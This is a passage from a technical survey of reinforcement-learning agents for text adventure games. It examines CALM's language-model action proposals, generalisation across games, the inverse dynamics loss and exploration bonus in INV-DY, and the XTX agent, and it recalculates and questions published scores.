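$$\mathcal{L}_{LM}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(a,c)}\big[\log p_\theta(a \mid c)\big],$$

so the model learns to give a high probability to whatever the players did next. The players were experienced but often new to the game, and they made mistakes. CALM therefore learns what people tend to try, which isn't always what works.

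During play, CALM proposes its 30 most probable commands, and DRRN learns Q-values for these in the usual way. Another small model learns to recognise replies that mean a command has failed and filters out such commands. The researchers kept CALM's weights fixed because they feared that training it on a game's points would make it overfit to that game.

In the living room of *Zork I*, CALM's proposals include "east", "open case", "turn on lantern" and "move rug". A simpler version counts which words follow one another in the transcripts and takes its nouns from the observation. Its proposals include "lock room" and "knock on door". Drawing words at random from the game's vocabulary can produce "eat troll with egg".

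The table shows average normalised scores over 28 Jericho games. The researchers trained five agents per game for the main version of CALM and one per game for most variants.

| Source of the commands | What chooses among them | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| CALM | DRRN | 9.4% |
| CALM, with transcripts of some test games | DRRN | 10.9% |
| CALM, without GPT-2's pretraining | DRRN | 6.8% |
| Word-counting version | DRRN | 5.5% |
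| CALM | random choice | 1.8% |
| NAIL's hand-written rules | NAIL | 5.6% |
| Jericho's list of valid actions | DRRN | 13.0% |

General pretraining and training on the transcripts both helped. Without general pretraining, the score fell by more than a quarter. GPT-2 without the transcripts didn't produce commands that the games' parsers could handle. But good suggestions weren't enough, because an agent that picked among CALM's proposals at random scored very little.

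This result is the strongest evidence so far that words help, because the knowledge in CALM comes from other texts and other games. A version of the agent with hashed observations couldn't have produced the proposed commands, though it might still have chosen among them. DRRN's own task is the same as before, and the experiment doesn't show whether it uses the meaning of the 30 commands or only memorizes them.

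Yao and colleagues were surprised that CALM beat the supplied list on 8 of the 28 games, outscoring both DRRN and KG-A2C. They suggest that CALM leaves out valid but pointless commands that people never type, such as "throw egg at sword", and sometimes finds useful commands missing from Jericho's list.

The eight wins may overstate CALM's advantage. Only seven are clear in the printed scores, and *Zork III* looks like a tie at 0.5. Several of the seven are tiny, such as 1.4 points against 1.3 out of 250 on *Spirit*. The large ones are *Detective*, *Inhumane* and *Snacktime*. On *Detective*, CALM scored 289.7, far above the 197.8 that DRRN scored with the list in 2019, but the 2021 version of DRRN, also with the list, scored 290. On *Inhumane*, DRRN went from 0.7 to 21.1 between the same two experiments, close to CALM's 25.7. The later runs used a fixed random seed, so the comparison isn't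 exact. Still, much of CALM's advantage on these two games may come from comparing it with an old implementation of DRRN.

CALM also scored nothing on *Pentari*, where HASH with the list collected 51.9 points out of 70, and nothing on *Adventureland*, where DRRN with the list collected 20.6 out of 100. Presumably it never proposed some command that those games require. Overall, though, CALM's proposals weren't the main limit. If DRRN had been able to repeat its best episode with CALM on each game, it would have averaged 14.7%, more than it did with the list.

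### Learning commands without a language model

Ryu, Fang and colleagues (2023) dispute that an agent needs a language model for this in *A Minimal Approach for Natural Language Action Space in Text-based Games*. Their agent, TAC, builds a command by choosing a template and then the objects to fill it. During training, it sometimes takes a random command from Jericho's list instead of its own, and it also learns to predict which templates and objects the list contains. It doesn't have the list during testing. Across ten games, TAC's average normalised score was 0.33, compared with 0.15 for CALM.

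Ryu and colleagues consider the comparison fair because, in their view, all earlier agents used valid actions somewhere in training. But it matters which games those actions came from. TAC learned which commands are valid over thousands of episodes of the game it was tested on, so it could memorise them much as DRRN memorises values. CALM learned from people playing other games. TAC's result shows that an agent can learn one game's commands without knowing English beforehand, but not that it could suggest a sensible command in a game it had never played.

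Many researchers still give agents a list of actions to choose from. The prompt in *Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tells a language model playing Jericho games to choose only from the reference actions whenever it receives them. *Learning to Play Like Humans* (2025) compares language models that write their own commands with older agents, including DRRN, that pick from the list, so the two sets of scores measure rather different skills.

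### Five games are not enough

Zelinka (2018), in *Baselines for Reinforcement Learning in Text Games*, used six games that offer the player a menu of choices to test directly whether an agent could play a game it had never seen. He and colleagues had developed DRRN on two of these games. Zelinka's agent used the same LSTM for observations and commands, in the hope that what it learned about a word in either would carry over to the other.

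In the leave-one-out test, the agent trained on five games and then played the sixth without further training. The table compares its average reward with those of random play and other training schemes.

| Game | Random play | Trained on this game | Trained on the other five | Trained on the other five, then this one | Trained on all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Saving John* | −8.6 | 19.4 | −11.2 | 19.4 | 19.4 |
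| *Machine of Death* | −10.8 | 15.4 | −15.1 | 8.7 | 21.0 |
| *Cat Simulator 2016* | −0.6 | 19.4 | 5.7 | 19.4 | 19.4 |
| *Star Court* | −11.6 | −2.2 | −13.2 | −13.3 | −8.2 |
| *The Red Hair* | −11.4 | 19.3 | −10.0 | 19.3 | 19.3 |
| *Transit* | −10.1 | 19.5 | −10.2 | 19.5 | 19.5 |

The agent clearly beat random play in only one game it hadn't seen, *Cat Simulator 2016*. It did worse than random on four of the other five, though the difference on *Transit* was tiny. Training on five games first also slowed its learning of the sixth. This resembles the result on *Zork III*, where DRRN encoders did worse than random codes.

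Yet a single agent could play all six games, four of them perfectly. This doesn't prove general skill, since a large enough lookup table could also cover six games. *Machine of Death* may be an exception, because the agent scored higher on it when trained on all six games together. Zelinka suggests that something from the other games may have helped.

Zelinka attributes the failure mostly to a lack of shared words and phrases. The figures for single words don't fit this explanation well. In *The Red Hair*, 92% of the words also occur in the other games, more than for any other game, yet the agent barely beat random play there. Shared phrases may be much rarer, as Zelinka points out. Five short games and a few rewards may also be too little for an agent to learn English from.

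Yin and May (2020), in *Zero Shot Learning of Text Adventure Games with Sentence Level Semantics*, report more success with a related deep Q-learning agent, which could play unseen, unrelated games without further training. They attribute this to the agent grouping together different descriptions of the same state. So Zelinka's result doesn't show that this kind of learning can't generalise.

### Training on hundreds of games

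Most later work avoids the shortage of games by generating them. In *Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs to Generalize on Text-Based Games*, Adhikari, Yuan and colleagues (2020) used TextWorld to generate cooking games, in which the player finds a recipe, collects the ingredients and prepares them as instructed. Slicing a carrot that should be diced ends the game. The recipes and maps differ from game to game. At each level of difficulty, the researchers trained agents on up to 100 games and ran the final test on 20 new ones.

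The GATA agent maintains a graph of its estimate of the game's state, such as which room lies north of which and whether the carrot is sliced. On average, its best version scored 24% more than a comparable agent that read only the text. After training on 100 games, a variant that received the true graph from the game software scored 95% of the available points on new games at each of the two lowest levels. The text-only agent scored 62.5% and 32% at those levels.

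The true state helps a great deal here, even in games the agent has never played, whereas in Gu and colleagues' experiment it was almost useless without text, even in the game on which the agent trained. The two experiments used different games and agents, but they also presented the state in different forms. A graph consists of parts, and a part such as "the carrot is sliced" is the same in every game. The agent still has to see these parts in enough combinations, since with only 20 training games, the variant with the true graph did worse than the text-only agent at the easiest level.

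In *Perceiving the World*, Xu, Fang and colleagues (2022) built a question-guided agent with two components that answer yes-or-no questions. One predicts whether a subtask, such as getting the apple, is available now. The other predicts whether a command is relevant to the current subtask. Taking the beef, for example, doesn't help with frying the chicken. Xu and colleagues trained both components on answers that people gave while playing simple cooking games, then froze them and trained the rest of the agent on harder games through rewards.

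The table gives normalised scores on new games. The last column shows how agents trained on medium games did on new simple ones.

| Agent | Medium | Hard | Simple, after training on medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question-guided | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| GATA with true graphs | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| Imitation of people on simple games | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.76 |
| The same, then trained on rewards | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.44 |

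The question-guided agent learned much faster than GATA. A fifth of the way through training, it scored 0.66 on medium games, compared with GATA's 0.31. By the end of training, its lead on medium games was less certain because GATA's scores varied widely between runs (standard deviation 0.18).

GATA scored poorly on simple games for an agent that had learned to cook with three ingredients. The question-guided agent had an advantage there because its components came from simple games. In the last row, as with the fine-tuned language models in Gruppi and colleagues' study, training on rewards made an agent worse after it had learned something useful from people.

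However, Xu and colleagues built every agent in this experiment on the version of GATA that receives the true graph instead of text observations, so the agents read only commands and subtasks. The scores show that knowledge about cooking tasks transfers to new games, but they are little evidence of whether an agent can extract that knowledge from a description of a kitchen.

### New games with old words

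Generated games are also a limited test of meaning. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) notes that TextWorld draws on a controlled vocabulary, whereas the human-written games in Jericho have no common grammar. A new cooking game rearranges familiar words, so an agent could handle it with one arbitrary code for "carrot" and another for "dice", as long as the codes stayed the same in every game.

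Such studies now normally include held-out games. *Memorilla* (2026), which gives language models a compressed memory of earlier turns, tests them on TextWorld games they didn't see in training, some with as many as 65 rooms. But an agent can still earn reward in an unseen game by remembering old commands. The hash agent of Gruppi and colleagues, for instance, coped with new medium-level tidying games as long as the objects were familiar. Neither Adhikari and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues included a hash agent, so it isn't clear how much of their agents' success on new recipes a hash agent could have matched.

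## How the inverse dynamics loss works

Yao and colleagues' own remedy keeps the single game and the list of valid actions, but gives DRRN a second task during training. For each stored move, the agent has to use the observations before and after it to work out which command it issued. If a leaflet has appeared in the inventory, for instance, the command was probably "take leaflet". The replay buffer contains the command, so every move comes with a correct answer, while far fewer moves earn points.

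### Features that identify the action

The idea comes from video games. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) wanted an agent to explore even when the game gave it almost no points, so they rewarded it for reaching situations it had failed to predict. But in their example, an agent that predicts raw pixels can keep watching leaves move in a breeze instead of exploring. It can't predict where each leaf will be in the next frame, so its error never falls and it keeps earning the reward.

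They therefore had the agent predict a summary of the next frame, $\phi(s_{t+1})$, instead of its pixels. The summary should include whatever the agent can control and whatever can affect the agent, such as a vehicle with another driver, but not the leaves. To get this, they trained the encoder $\phi$ together with a network that predicts the action $a_t$, taken between the two frames, from $\phi(s_t)$ and $\phi(s_{t+1})$. The leaves don't help predict the action, so training does not push $\phi$ to record them.

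A network that predicts the action in this way is an inverse dynamics model. A forward model predicts the next state from the current state and the action. Pathak and colleagues used an inverse model to learn $\phi$ and a forward model's error in predicting $\phi(s_{t+1})$ as the exploration bonus. The network that chose the actions had a separate encoder.

INV-DY is simpler because it has no forward model and uses the inverse model's error as its bonus. It also trains the same encoder $f_o$ that the Q-network uses, so the inverse task directly changes the vectors the agent uses to choose actions.

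### From two observations to a command

For a stored move from observation $o$ to observation $o'$ by command $a$, the inverse model works as follows:

1. The encoder $f_o$ turns each observation into a vector.
2. A small network $g_{inv}$ takes the two vectors end to end and returns a single vector, $h$.
3. A GRU decoder $d$ starts from $h$ and generates the command one token at a time. At each position, it gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary.

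The probability of the whole command is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. The inverse dynamics loss is the negative logarithm of that product:

$$\mathcal{L}_{inv}(\phi,\theta) = -\log p_d\big(a \mid g_{inv}([f_o(o);\, f_o(o')])\big).$$

Here $\phi$ again stands for DRRN's own weights, and $\theta$ for the weights of $g_{inv}$ and $d$.

This loss doesn't involve the command encoder $f_a$, so Yao and colleagues added an action-reconstruction loss. The same decoder has to recover the command from its own vector:

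$$\mathcal{L}_{dec}(\phi,\theta) = -\log p_d\big(a \mid f_a(a)\big).$$

The two tasks share a decoder, which must recover "open trap" both from the change between two observations and from the encoded command. This makes the two vectors more likely to be similar but doesn't guarantee it.

Training reduces all three losses together:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{TD} + \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{inv} + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_{dec}, \qquad \lambda_1 = \lambda_2 = 1.$$

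The agent also receives the inverse loss as a bonus, $r^+ = \mathcal{L}_{inv}$. As Tuyls and colleagues explain, the TD loss adds this bonus to the game's points, so Q-values estimate future points plus bonuses. The published code has separate settings for the two extra losses and the bonus, and its example command sets all three to 1. During play, the agent picks commands from Jericho's list by their Q-values, as DRRN does, and doesn't use $g_{inv}$ or the decoder.

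Microsoft Research's blog post describes the agent as choosing the command from the valid actions available. In its example, a player stands at the foot of a tall tree and then sits on a large branch, presumably after "climb tree". In the paper, the agent instead generates the words of the command with a recurrent decoder, which Tuyls and colleagues also describe.

The difference matters because choosing a command from a list is much easier than producing it word by word. *Zork I* opens with four valid actions, so a uniform guess among them has a loss of $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$. If a decoder guessed uniformly among the 697 words that the game recognises, a two-word command would have a loss of $2\ln 697 \approx 13.1$. To choose, a model would also need only enough information to rule out the other commands on the list, whereas a decoder has to produce each word.

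### "Open trap", early and late in training

Suppose that the agent has moved the rug in the living room and issues "open trap". Early in training, the decoder gives "open" a probability of 0.5 and then "trap" a probability of 0.4. Later, it gives them 0.9 and 0.95. Leaving out the marker that ends a command, the losses are

$$-\ln(0.5 \times 0.4) \approx 1.61 \qquad\text{and}\qquad -\ln(0.9 \times 0.95) \approx 0.16.$$

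The decoder applies softmax to the tokens' raw scores to get their probabilities. The derivative of the loss with respect to the correct token's score is that token's probability minus 1, so a training step raises the score in proportion to how far the probability falls short of 1. The last row of the table assumes that opening the trap door earns no points, that the best next command has a Q-value of 20, and that $\gamma = 0.9$. Without a bonus, the revised estimate for "open trap" would be 18.

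| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Upward push on the score of "open" | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Upward push on the score of "trap" | 0.6 | 0.05 |
| Inverse loss, which is also the bonus | 1.61 | 0.16 |
| Revised estimate for "open trap" | 19.61 | 18.16 |

The pushes on the two correct words add up to 1.1 early on and 0.15 later. They pass back through the decoder and $g_{inv}$ to $f_o$, and change how it encodes both observations. This happens even when the Q-value of "open trap" is already correct and the TD loss would not change the encoder. The encoder can therefore learn from moves that bring no reward, either immediately or later.

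Training lowers the inverse loss, but the bonus gives the agent more reward for issuing commands for which the loss is still high. Tuyls and colleagues describe this as a reward for under-explored actions. They also suggest that the Q-network may learn from past bonuses to recognise new commands before trying them.

### Why the decoder has to produce words

Comparing vectors would seem simpler than generating text. The encoder $f_a$ already gives the command a vector, so one could train $g_{inv}$ to match it by reducing

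$$\big\|f_a(a) - g_{inv}([f_o(o);\, f_o(o')])\big\|^2.$$

But training adjusts both of the vectors being compared. If $f_a$ gave every command the vector $(0,0)$ and $g_{inv}$ always returned $(0,0)$, the loss would be zero and the vectors would contain no information. Yao and colleagues give this failure, called representation collapse, in a footnote as the reason for decoding back to text. The TD loss would discourage a complete collapse, because commands with different Q-values need different vectors. However, it wouldn't preserve differences that don't affect Q-values, which are the ones INV-DY is supposed to preserve.

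The decoder has to predict the words of a command, which training can't change. If the encoder gave every observation the same vector, the decoder would return the same probabilities after every move, and could do no better than match how often each command occurs. With four equally common commands, its average loss could not fall below 1.39. To lower the loss further, the encoder has to give different vectors to at least some observations.

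Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf (2026), in *Sensorimotor World Models*, found that an inverse dynamics term can prevent collapse without any other safeguard. Their model encodes images and predicts the vector of the next image from the current one and the action. The loss for this forward prediction, $\mathcal{L}_{fwd}$, has the same weakness as the vector comparison above, since a constant vector is perfectly predictable. They therefore minimised

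$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{fwd} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{inv},$$

where the inverse loss is the squared error in predicting the real action. In a toy world with one movable dot on a white canvas, setting $\lambda$ to zero gave all images essentially the same vector. With the inverse loss, the vectors had 64 numbers but varied in only two main directions, matching the dot's two coordinates. In a harder task, which involved moving a cube with a simulated robot gripper, planning with the model succeeded 84% of the time. A rival method that spreads the vectors into a Gaussian cloud succeeded 59% of the time.

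These results support Yao and colleagues' choice of a fixed target, though the 2026 model has a forward loss that rewards collapse and DRRN does not. An encoder that avoids collapse can also still lose information. In another toy world, the agent could move a triangle but not rotate it, and the triangle turned at random. When Ivashkov and colleagues trained a second network to redraw the images from the vectors, it drew a blurred blob in the right place, because the encoder had kept the triangle's position but lost its orientation.

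### What the loss can leave out

Losing the orientation does no harm if no reward ever depends on it. Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?*, proved that an inverse objective can also discard facts that the agent needs. They call a representation sufficient if it merges two states only when every action has the same optimal Q-value in both. With $Z_t$ as the representation at time $t$ and $A_t$ as the action, the inverse objective is

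$$J_{inv} = I(A_t;\, Z_{t+k} \mid Z_t) = H(A_t \mid Z_t) - H(A_t \mid Z_t, Z_{t+k}).$$

$H$ measures uncertainty, so $J_{inv}$ is how much knowing a later state reduces uncertainty about the action. INV-DY uses the state one move later, so $k = 1$.

Their counterexample has two states, $s_0$ and $s_1$, and two actions. Action $a_0$ leads to the reward from $s_0$, and $a_1$ leads to it from $s_1$. If the representation merges $s_0$ and $s_1$, the agent's action can still be inferred from the next state, so $J_{inv}$ is at its maximum. But the agent can no longer choose the right action for each state, so it earns an average of 0.5 instead of 1.

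Rakelly (2022), in a blog post of the same title, illustrates this with a car approaching a traffic light. What happens next shows whether the car stopped or went, so the inverse model doesn't need the colour of the light, although the driver does. Requiring the representation to also predict the immediate reward doesn't solve the problem, because the reward differs only after the car has acted.

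The proof shows a gap in the 2017 argument. Pathak and colleagues wanted to keep things that can affect the agent, such as another driver's vehicle, but these may not help identify the agent's action.

Rakelly and colleagues also tested this in a video game in which a paddle catches falling fruit. They trained encoders on 50,000 moves of random play, froze them, and then trained agents on their output. With the inverse objective, the agent learned more slowly and levelled off at a lower score, and a separate network couldn't accurately locate the fruit from the encoder's output. However, they had deliberately selected the most compressed encoder that satisfied the objective, and an inverse loss allows the encoder to discard information about the fruit but doesn't require it to.

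The proof doesn't directly apply to INV-DY, which doesn't compress its vectors in this way and keeps the TD loss, which trains the agent to estimate long-run rewards rather than just the immediate one. Once the agent has learned that a difference between two situations affects its points, the TD loss pushes their vectors apart. The risk is greatest for facts that don't help identify a command and haven't yet affected the agent's points.

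In *Zork I*, the inverse model can recognise "down" from the change of room, whether or not the player has the lantern, but it needs the inventory to recognise "take lantern". The loss therefore encourages $f_o$ to encode the lantern long before the agent first survives underground. It does less to encourage encoding the thief, because he comes and goes whatever the player types.

An inverse model that looks only one move ahead can also let the encoder merge states that should stay separate. *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models* (2022) gives the example of six states in a ring, where one action moves forward and the other moves back. Suppose an encoder merges each state with the one opposite, leaving three. Forward and backward moves still lead to different merged states, so the inverse model predicts every action correctly, even though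 the agent can't tell which side of the ring it is on.

Predicting the first action from states several moves apart can help, but *Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need* (2024) gives cases where this also merges states that should stay separate. The practical harm may be small. *Inverse Dynamics Pretraining Learns Good Representations for Multitask Imitation* (2023) varied the number of steps in three simulated control tasks and found little difference, though these tasks had none of the irrelevant background changes that motivate using more steps.

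### Meaning or word matching

Yao and colleagues hoped the decoder would make the vectors carry more of the game's semantics, but many commands are easy to name without much understanding. The game's reply to "open mailbox" begins "Opening the small mailbox", which contains the noun and nearly the verb. After "take leaflet", the inventory has a new item, and a model could name most such commands by producing "take" followed by the new item's name.

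HASH could not represent even that rule, which applies to a leaflet, a sword or a lantern and connects the verb "take" with what taking does. The TD loss does not directly train the encoder to represent this common effect, since picking up a leaflet and picking up a sword may have different values. The decoder's task is easier if $f_o$ represents the effect in the same way each time, so the inverse loss does favour meaning in this limited sense.

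But the loss doesn't rule out memorising. An agent that keeps replaying one opening could learn the command for each pair of observations separately. After climbing the same tree a thousand times, it could predict "climb tree" without inferring anything about trees and branches. INV-DY's encoders and decoder also start untrained, so, like DRRN, it would on average learn just as well if made-up words replaced the English ones.

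The reconstruction loss requires even less, because the decoder only has to repeat the words that $f_a$ has just read. To make this possible, $f_a$ has to keep synonyms distinguishable, even when the difference doesn't matter in the game. For example, the same sword appears in Jericho's list as "antiquity" at one point and "elvish" at another.

A low inverse loss on familiar moves is therefore weak evidence of understanding. A better test would measure the loss on moves the agent has never made, preferably with new objects or new wording. The 2021 paper doesn't report how accurately INV-DY predicts commands for familiar or new moves. It relies on indirect evidence from the agent's scores, the maps of its vectors and the transfer to *Zork III*.

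### When the bonus misleads

A bonus for prediction errors guides an agent well only if the errors shrink with experience. The standard example of forward-model errors that don't shrink is the "noisy TV", a screen of random images. Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues (2022) explain in *Curiosity in Hindsight* that unpredictable areas like this can trap an agent rewarded for failed predictions. INV-DY is less exposed to this problem. If the game adds a random sentence about a songbird, a forward model can't predict it, but the inverse model can still infer from the inventory that the action was "take leaflet".

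INV-DY has trouble when different commands have the same visible result, a limit that Ivashkov and colleagues acknowledge for their own model. The maze in *Zork I* is full of such cases, because a move between two of its identically described rooms leaves the text the same, whichever way the player went. If the agent goes in four directions equally often, the loss can't fall below 1.39 per move. At $\gamma = 0.9$, an endless walk through such rooms would be worth

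$$\frac{1.39}{1-0.9} = 13.9$$

in bonuses, more than the 10 points for first entering the kitchen.

That may even have helped in this game. If the agent nearly always went north in the maze, the decoder would learn to predict "north", and a direction with a predicted probability of 5% would earn a bonus of about 3. The bonus would then push the agent to vary its route, which is a reasonable way to explore a maze. Microsoft Research reports that only INV-DY got through the maze, and attributes such exploration to better semantic understanding. The maze's ambiguity is another possible explanation, though nobody seems to have tested it.

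The formula also tends to give longer commands a larger bonus, because it adds up the losses of the individual tokens. If the decoder gives each correct word a probability of 0.8, "north" earns a bonus of 0.22 and "kill troll with sword" earns 0.89. Long commands are often more interesting than short ones, but "put leaflet in mailbox" would also earn 0.89.

Robotics provides some direct evidence that this kind of bonus can go wrong. Hong, Fu and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Active Exploration for Inverse Dynamics Model Learning*, rewarded an agent with the loss of an inverse model, as INV-DY does, in simulated tasks with robot arms and hands. The agent soon concentrated on moves too hard for the model to learn from. After the first 10,000 samples, the model's success rate dropped sharply. The researchers fixed this by replacing the reward $r$ with

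$$-|r - \delta|,$$

which is highest when the loss equals a chosen threshold $\delta$. With their default of $\delta = 1.5$, a loss of 1.6 would give a reward of −0.1, while a loss of 5 would give −3.5. The agent then looked for moves of moderate difficulty.

INV-DY has no such threshold, but it also earns points from the game, whereas the agent of Hong and colleagues had no other reward. The comparison therefore shows only what could happen with INV-DY.

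Even a bonus that works as intended makes Q-learning harder, because it keeps changing. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) points out that this is unavoidable, since new things become familiar. The bonus for "open trap" might start near 13 and end at 0.16. The agent then has to unlearn the high value and the values it has already passed back to earlier commands on the route.

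## Whether the inverse dynamics loss improves play

In the 2021 experiment, INV-DY scored slightly higher than DRRN, with an average normalised final score of 0.23 against 0.21 and an average maximum score of 0.40 against 0.38. HASH, which has no text meaning to preserve, had a higher final score than either (0.25) and nearly the same maximum as INV-DY (0.39).

About nine tenths of INV-DY's lead over DRRN in final scores comes from two games, *Pentari* (37.2 to 26.5) and *Dragon* (−2.7 to −5.0). Over the other ten games, the lead averages about a quarter of a percentage point. The extra loss helped most on *Pentari*, where HASH, an agent without language, scored even higher, at 51.9.

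Yao and colleagues put more weight on the maximum scores. They name *Dragon*, *Omniquest* and *Zork I* as three games on which INV-DY found scores that the other versions could not. INV-DY's maximum beats HASH's by one point on *Dragon* and five on *Omniquest*. The gap is much larger on *Zork I*, where INV-DY's three runs reached 54, 94 and 113 points and no run of any other version passed 55.

According to Microsoft Research, the agent got through the maze of identical passages, took a coin at one particular spot (10 points), reached the Cyclops Room at the exit and climbed to the Treasure Room (25 points). Adding these 35 points to a score of about 55 would give 90, close to the second run's 94.

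INV-DY rarely repeated these discoveries. Over the last 100 episodes, it averaged 43.1 points on *Zork I*, half its score in its best episodes and less than 4 points more than DRRN.

Microsoft Research credits the discoveries to better semantic understanding, but the exploration bonus alone might have sent the agent deeper into the maze. Training one agent with only the extra losses and another with only the bonus could test this. One could also give the bonus to HASH, whose decoder would have to memorise which command joins which pair of codes and would still make its largest errors on rarely tried commands. If that agent also reached the Treasure Room, semantic understanding would not be needed to explain the result. The 2021 paper reports none of these runs.

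### The same agents on newer software

Tuyls and colleagues included INV-DY when they reran DRRN on updated software with added commands. They also ran five games with random events, in which the game sometimes inserts irrelevant sentences.

| Experiment | DRRN, final | INV-DY, final | DRRN, maximum | INV-DY, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, twelve games | 21% | 23% | 38% | 40% |
| Rerun, twelve games | 29.5% | 28.4% | 48.8% | 51.8% |
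| Rerun with random events, five games | 18.9% | 19.7% | 39.0% | 41.5% |

INV-DY's lead in final scores disappeared in the main rerun, largely because of *Pentari*, where it had led DRRN by 10.7 points in 2021 and now trailed by 11.1. Over the other eleven games, it was ahead by about a third of a percentage point. The overall difference is probably noise, since a reversal in one game was enough to change its sign.

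INV-DY's small lead with random events is no more reliable, because it depends on *Deephome*. DRRN averaged 43.0 points there, with a standard deviation of 20 between runs, while INV-DY averaged 58.4. Without the added commands, both averaged 58.2.

The results for maximum scores replicated better. In the main rerun, INV-DY had a higher maximum than DRRN on eight games and a lower one on two. Its best episodes on *Zork I* averaged 105 points, compared with 55 for DRRN, so the main finding of 2021 was not due to chance. The margins were small on the other two games that Yao and colleagues highlighted, at 8.7 to 8.0 on *Dragon* and 13.3 to 10.0 on *Omniquest*.

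Again, the discoveries hardly affected typical play. INV-DY's final score on *Zork I* was 44.1, with a standard deviation of 12.6, and DRRN's was 40.3. With random events, INV-DY still scored far higher than DRRN in its best episodes (85.7 to 55.7) but lower on average (36.9 to 41.3).

The length of the route helps explain this. In the run that Gu and colleagues printed, their agent needed 29 commands to reach the Treasure Room. An agent with a 95% chance of choosing the right command at every step would complete such a route only

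$$0.95^{29} \approx 23\%$$

of the time. To succeed in half its episodes, it would need to be right 97.6% of the time. INV-DY's bonus makes this harder, because rarely tried commands mostly lie off the route.

### Going back before exploring

Tuyls and colleagues built XTX (eXploit-Then-eXplore) to deal with this problem. It splits every episode into two phases. The agent first imitates its own best past episodes to get back to the furthest point it has reached, then explores from there with INV-DY.

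To choose the episodes to imitate, XTX first draws a score $u$ from all the scores it has seen, with probability

$$P(u) \propto \exp\big((u-\mu)/\sigma\big),$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of those scores. Suppose that it has seen scores of 0, 10, 35, 45 and 70 on *Zork I*. The mean is 32 and the standard deviation about 25, so XTX picks 70 about 57% of the time, 45 about 21% and 0 about 3%. Among the episodes with the chosen score, it strongly prefers the shortest, which tends to waste the fewest moves on things like picking up a sword and dropping it again.

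XTX draws ten episodes in this way and trains a small transformer to predict each command from the current observation and the last two commands. The agent follows this network until its score equals the best of the ten episodes or it has made as many moves as the longest. It then has at least 50 moves left to explore.

The first phase isn't pure imitation. The agent draws its commands from a mixture,

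$$\pi_\lambda = \lambda\,\pi_{\text{inv-dy}} + (1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{il}},$$

where $\pi_{\text{il}}$ is the imitating policy and $\pi_{\text{inv-dy}}$ the exploring one. In the first phase $\lambda = 1/(2T)$, where $T$ is the maximum length of an episode, and in the second $\lambda = 1$. At $T = 50$, the exploring policy therefore picks 1% of the commands in the first phase. This tiny amount of deviation matters, because a version without it got completely stuck on *Zork I*. Imitating throughout did badly, as did mixing the two policies equally throughout.

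### How much of the gain comes from INV-DY

To find out what INV-DY adds, Tuyls and colleagues also ran XTX-Uniform, which returns to promising situations as XTX does but then picks commands at random. It averaged 49.2% over the twelve games, compared with 28.4% for INV-DY alone and 56.3% for the full XTX. On these figures, about three quarters of XTX's gain over INV-DY comes from returning to those situations, and a quarter from exploring with INV-DY instead of at random.

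*Dragon* distorts this comparison. Its maximum score is supposed to be 25, but XTX averaged 96.7 by exploiting an integer underflow bug, in which a number that falls below the smallest value the program can store wraps around to a large one. XTX's best episodes reached 127, the largest number that fits in a signed byte, so the agent presumably lost points until its score wrapped around. XTX-Uniform reached 126. The published averages are consistent with counting *Dragon* as 100% for both XTX agents, while INV-DY's score there is negative.

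The next table shows the averages recalculated from each game's scores, first without *Dragon* and then for the five games that Tuyls and colleagues also ran with random events.

| Agent | All twelve games | Without *Dragon* | Five games, fixed | Same five, with random events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRRN | 29.5% | 33.5% | 22.2% | 18.9% |
| INV-DY | 28.4% | 31.9% | 19.9% | 19.7% |
| XTX-Uniform | 49.2% | 44.5% | 29.9% | 24.3% |
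| XTX | 56.3% | 52.3% | 39.9% | 31.8% |

Without *Dragon*, going back accounts for 12.6 percentage points of the gain over INV-DY, and better exploration accounts for 7.8. On the five games, the two contribute equally when there are no random events. With random events, going back adds only 4.6 points, while exploring with INV-DY adds 7.5. A remembered route is less useful when the thief or the troll may behave differently next time.

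In *Zork I*, returning to the edge of the known game helped little when the agent then chose at random among dozens of commands. XTX-Uniform, which explores this way, averaged 34.1 points, fewer than plain DRRN, and its best episodes reached only 52.3. XTX averaged 103.4, with best episodes of 152.7.

However, XTX-Uniform explores at random, so it lacks both the inverse dynamics loss and the Q-values that XTX's exploring policy learns from the game's points. A version of XTX that explored with plain DRRN would have isolated the effect of the loss and its bonus, but Tuyls and colleagues don't report one. They also tuned the size of the bonus for each game, choosing values between 0.1 and 2, whereas XTX-Uniform has no bonus to tune. The bonus probably helps on *Zork I*, since INV-DY made discoveries there without XTX, but its share of the average gain is unknown.

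### Removing the loss from a larger agent

Gu and colleagues come closer to isolating the loss's effect. Their agent, DRRN-LoG, also trains with inverse dynamics, and its score on *Zork I* fell when they removed only that loss. Removing the attention mechanism also lowered the score. They conclude that semantic representations are vital to the agent's success.

The test covers one game, and the result appears only in a graph. The agent's lower score without the extra task is evidence that the task helps it, but not that it helps by preserving meaning. The task also lets the encoders learn from moves that earn no reward, and that alone might help them tell situations apart sooner.

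The printed run gives a mixed impression of what the agent understands. The agent turns on the lantern in the dark cellar and knocks out the troll with the sword. It also takes the bag of coins, drops it, takes it again, and leaves it behind in the maze. Two moves after reaching the Treasure Room, it has teleported itself to a temple and throws its only lantern at an inscribed prayer. An exploring agent picks some commands more or less at random, so neither the good moves nor the silly ones prove much about what it understands.

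### Naming the action in language-model agents

In 2026 several groups gave language-model agents similar tasks. The purpose was to help the agents learn from every observation, since most of them receive only a single reward at the end of a long task. These models can already read, so the tasks no longer have to teach an encoder from scratch.

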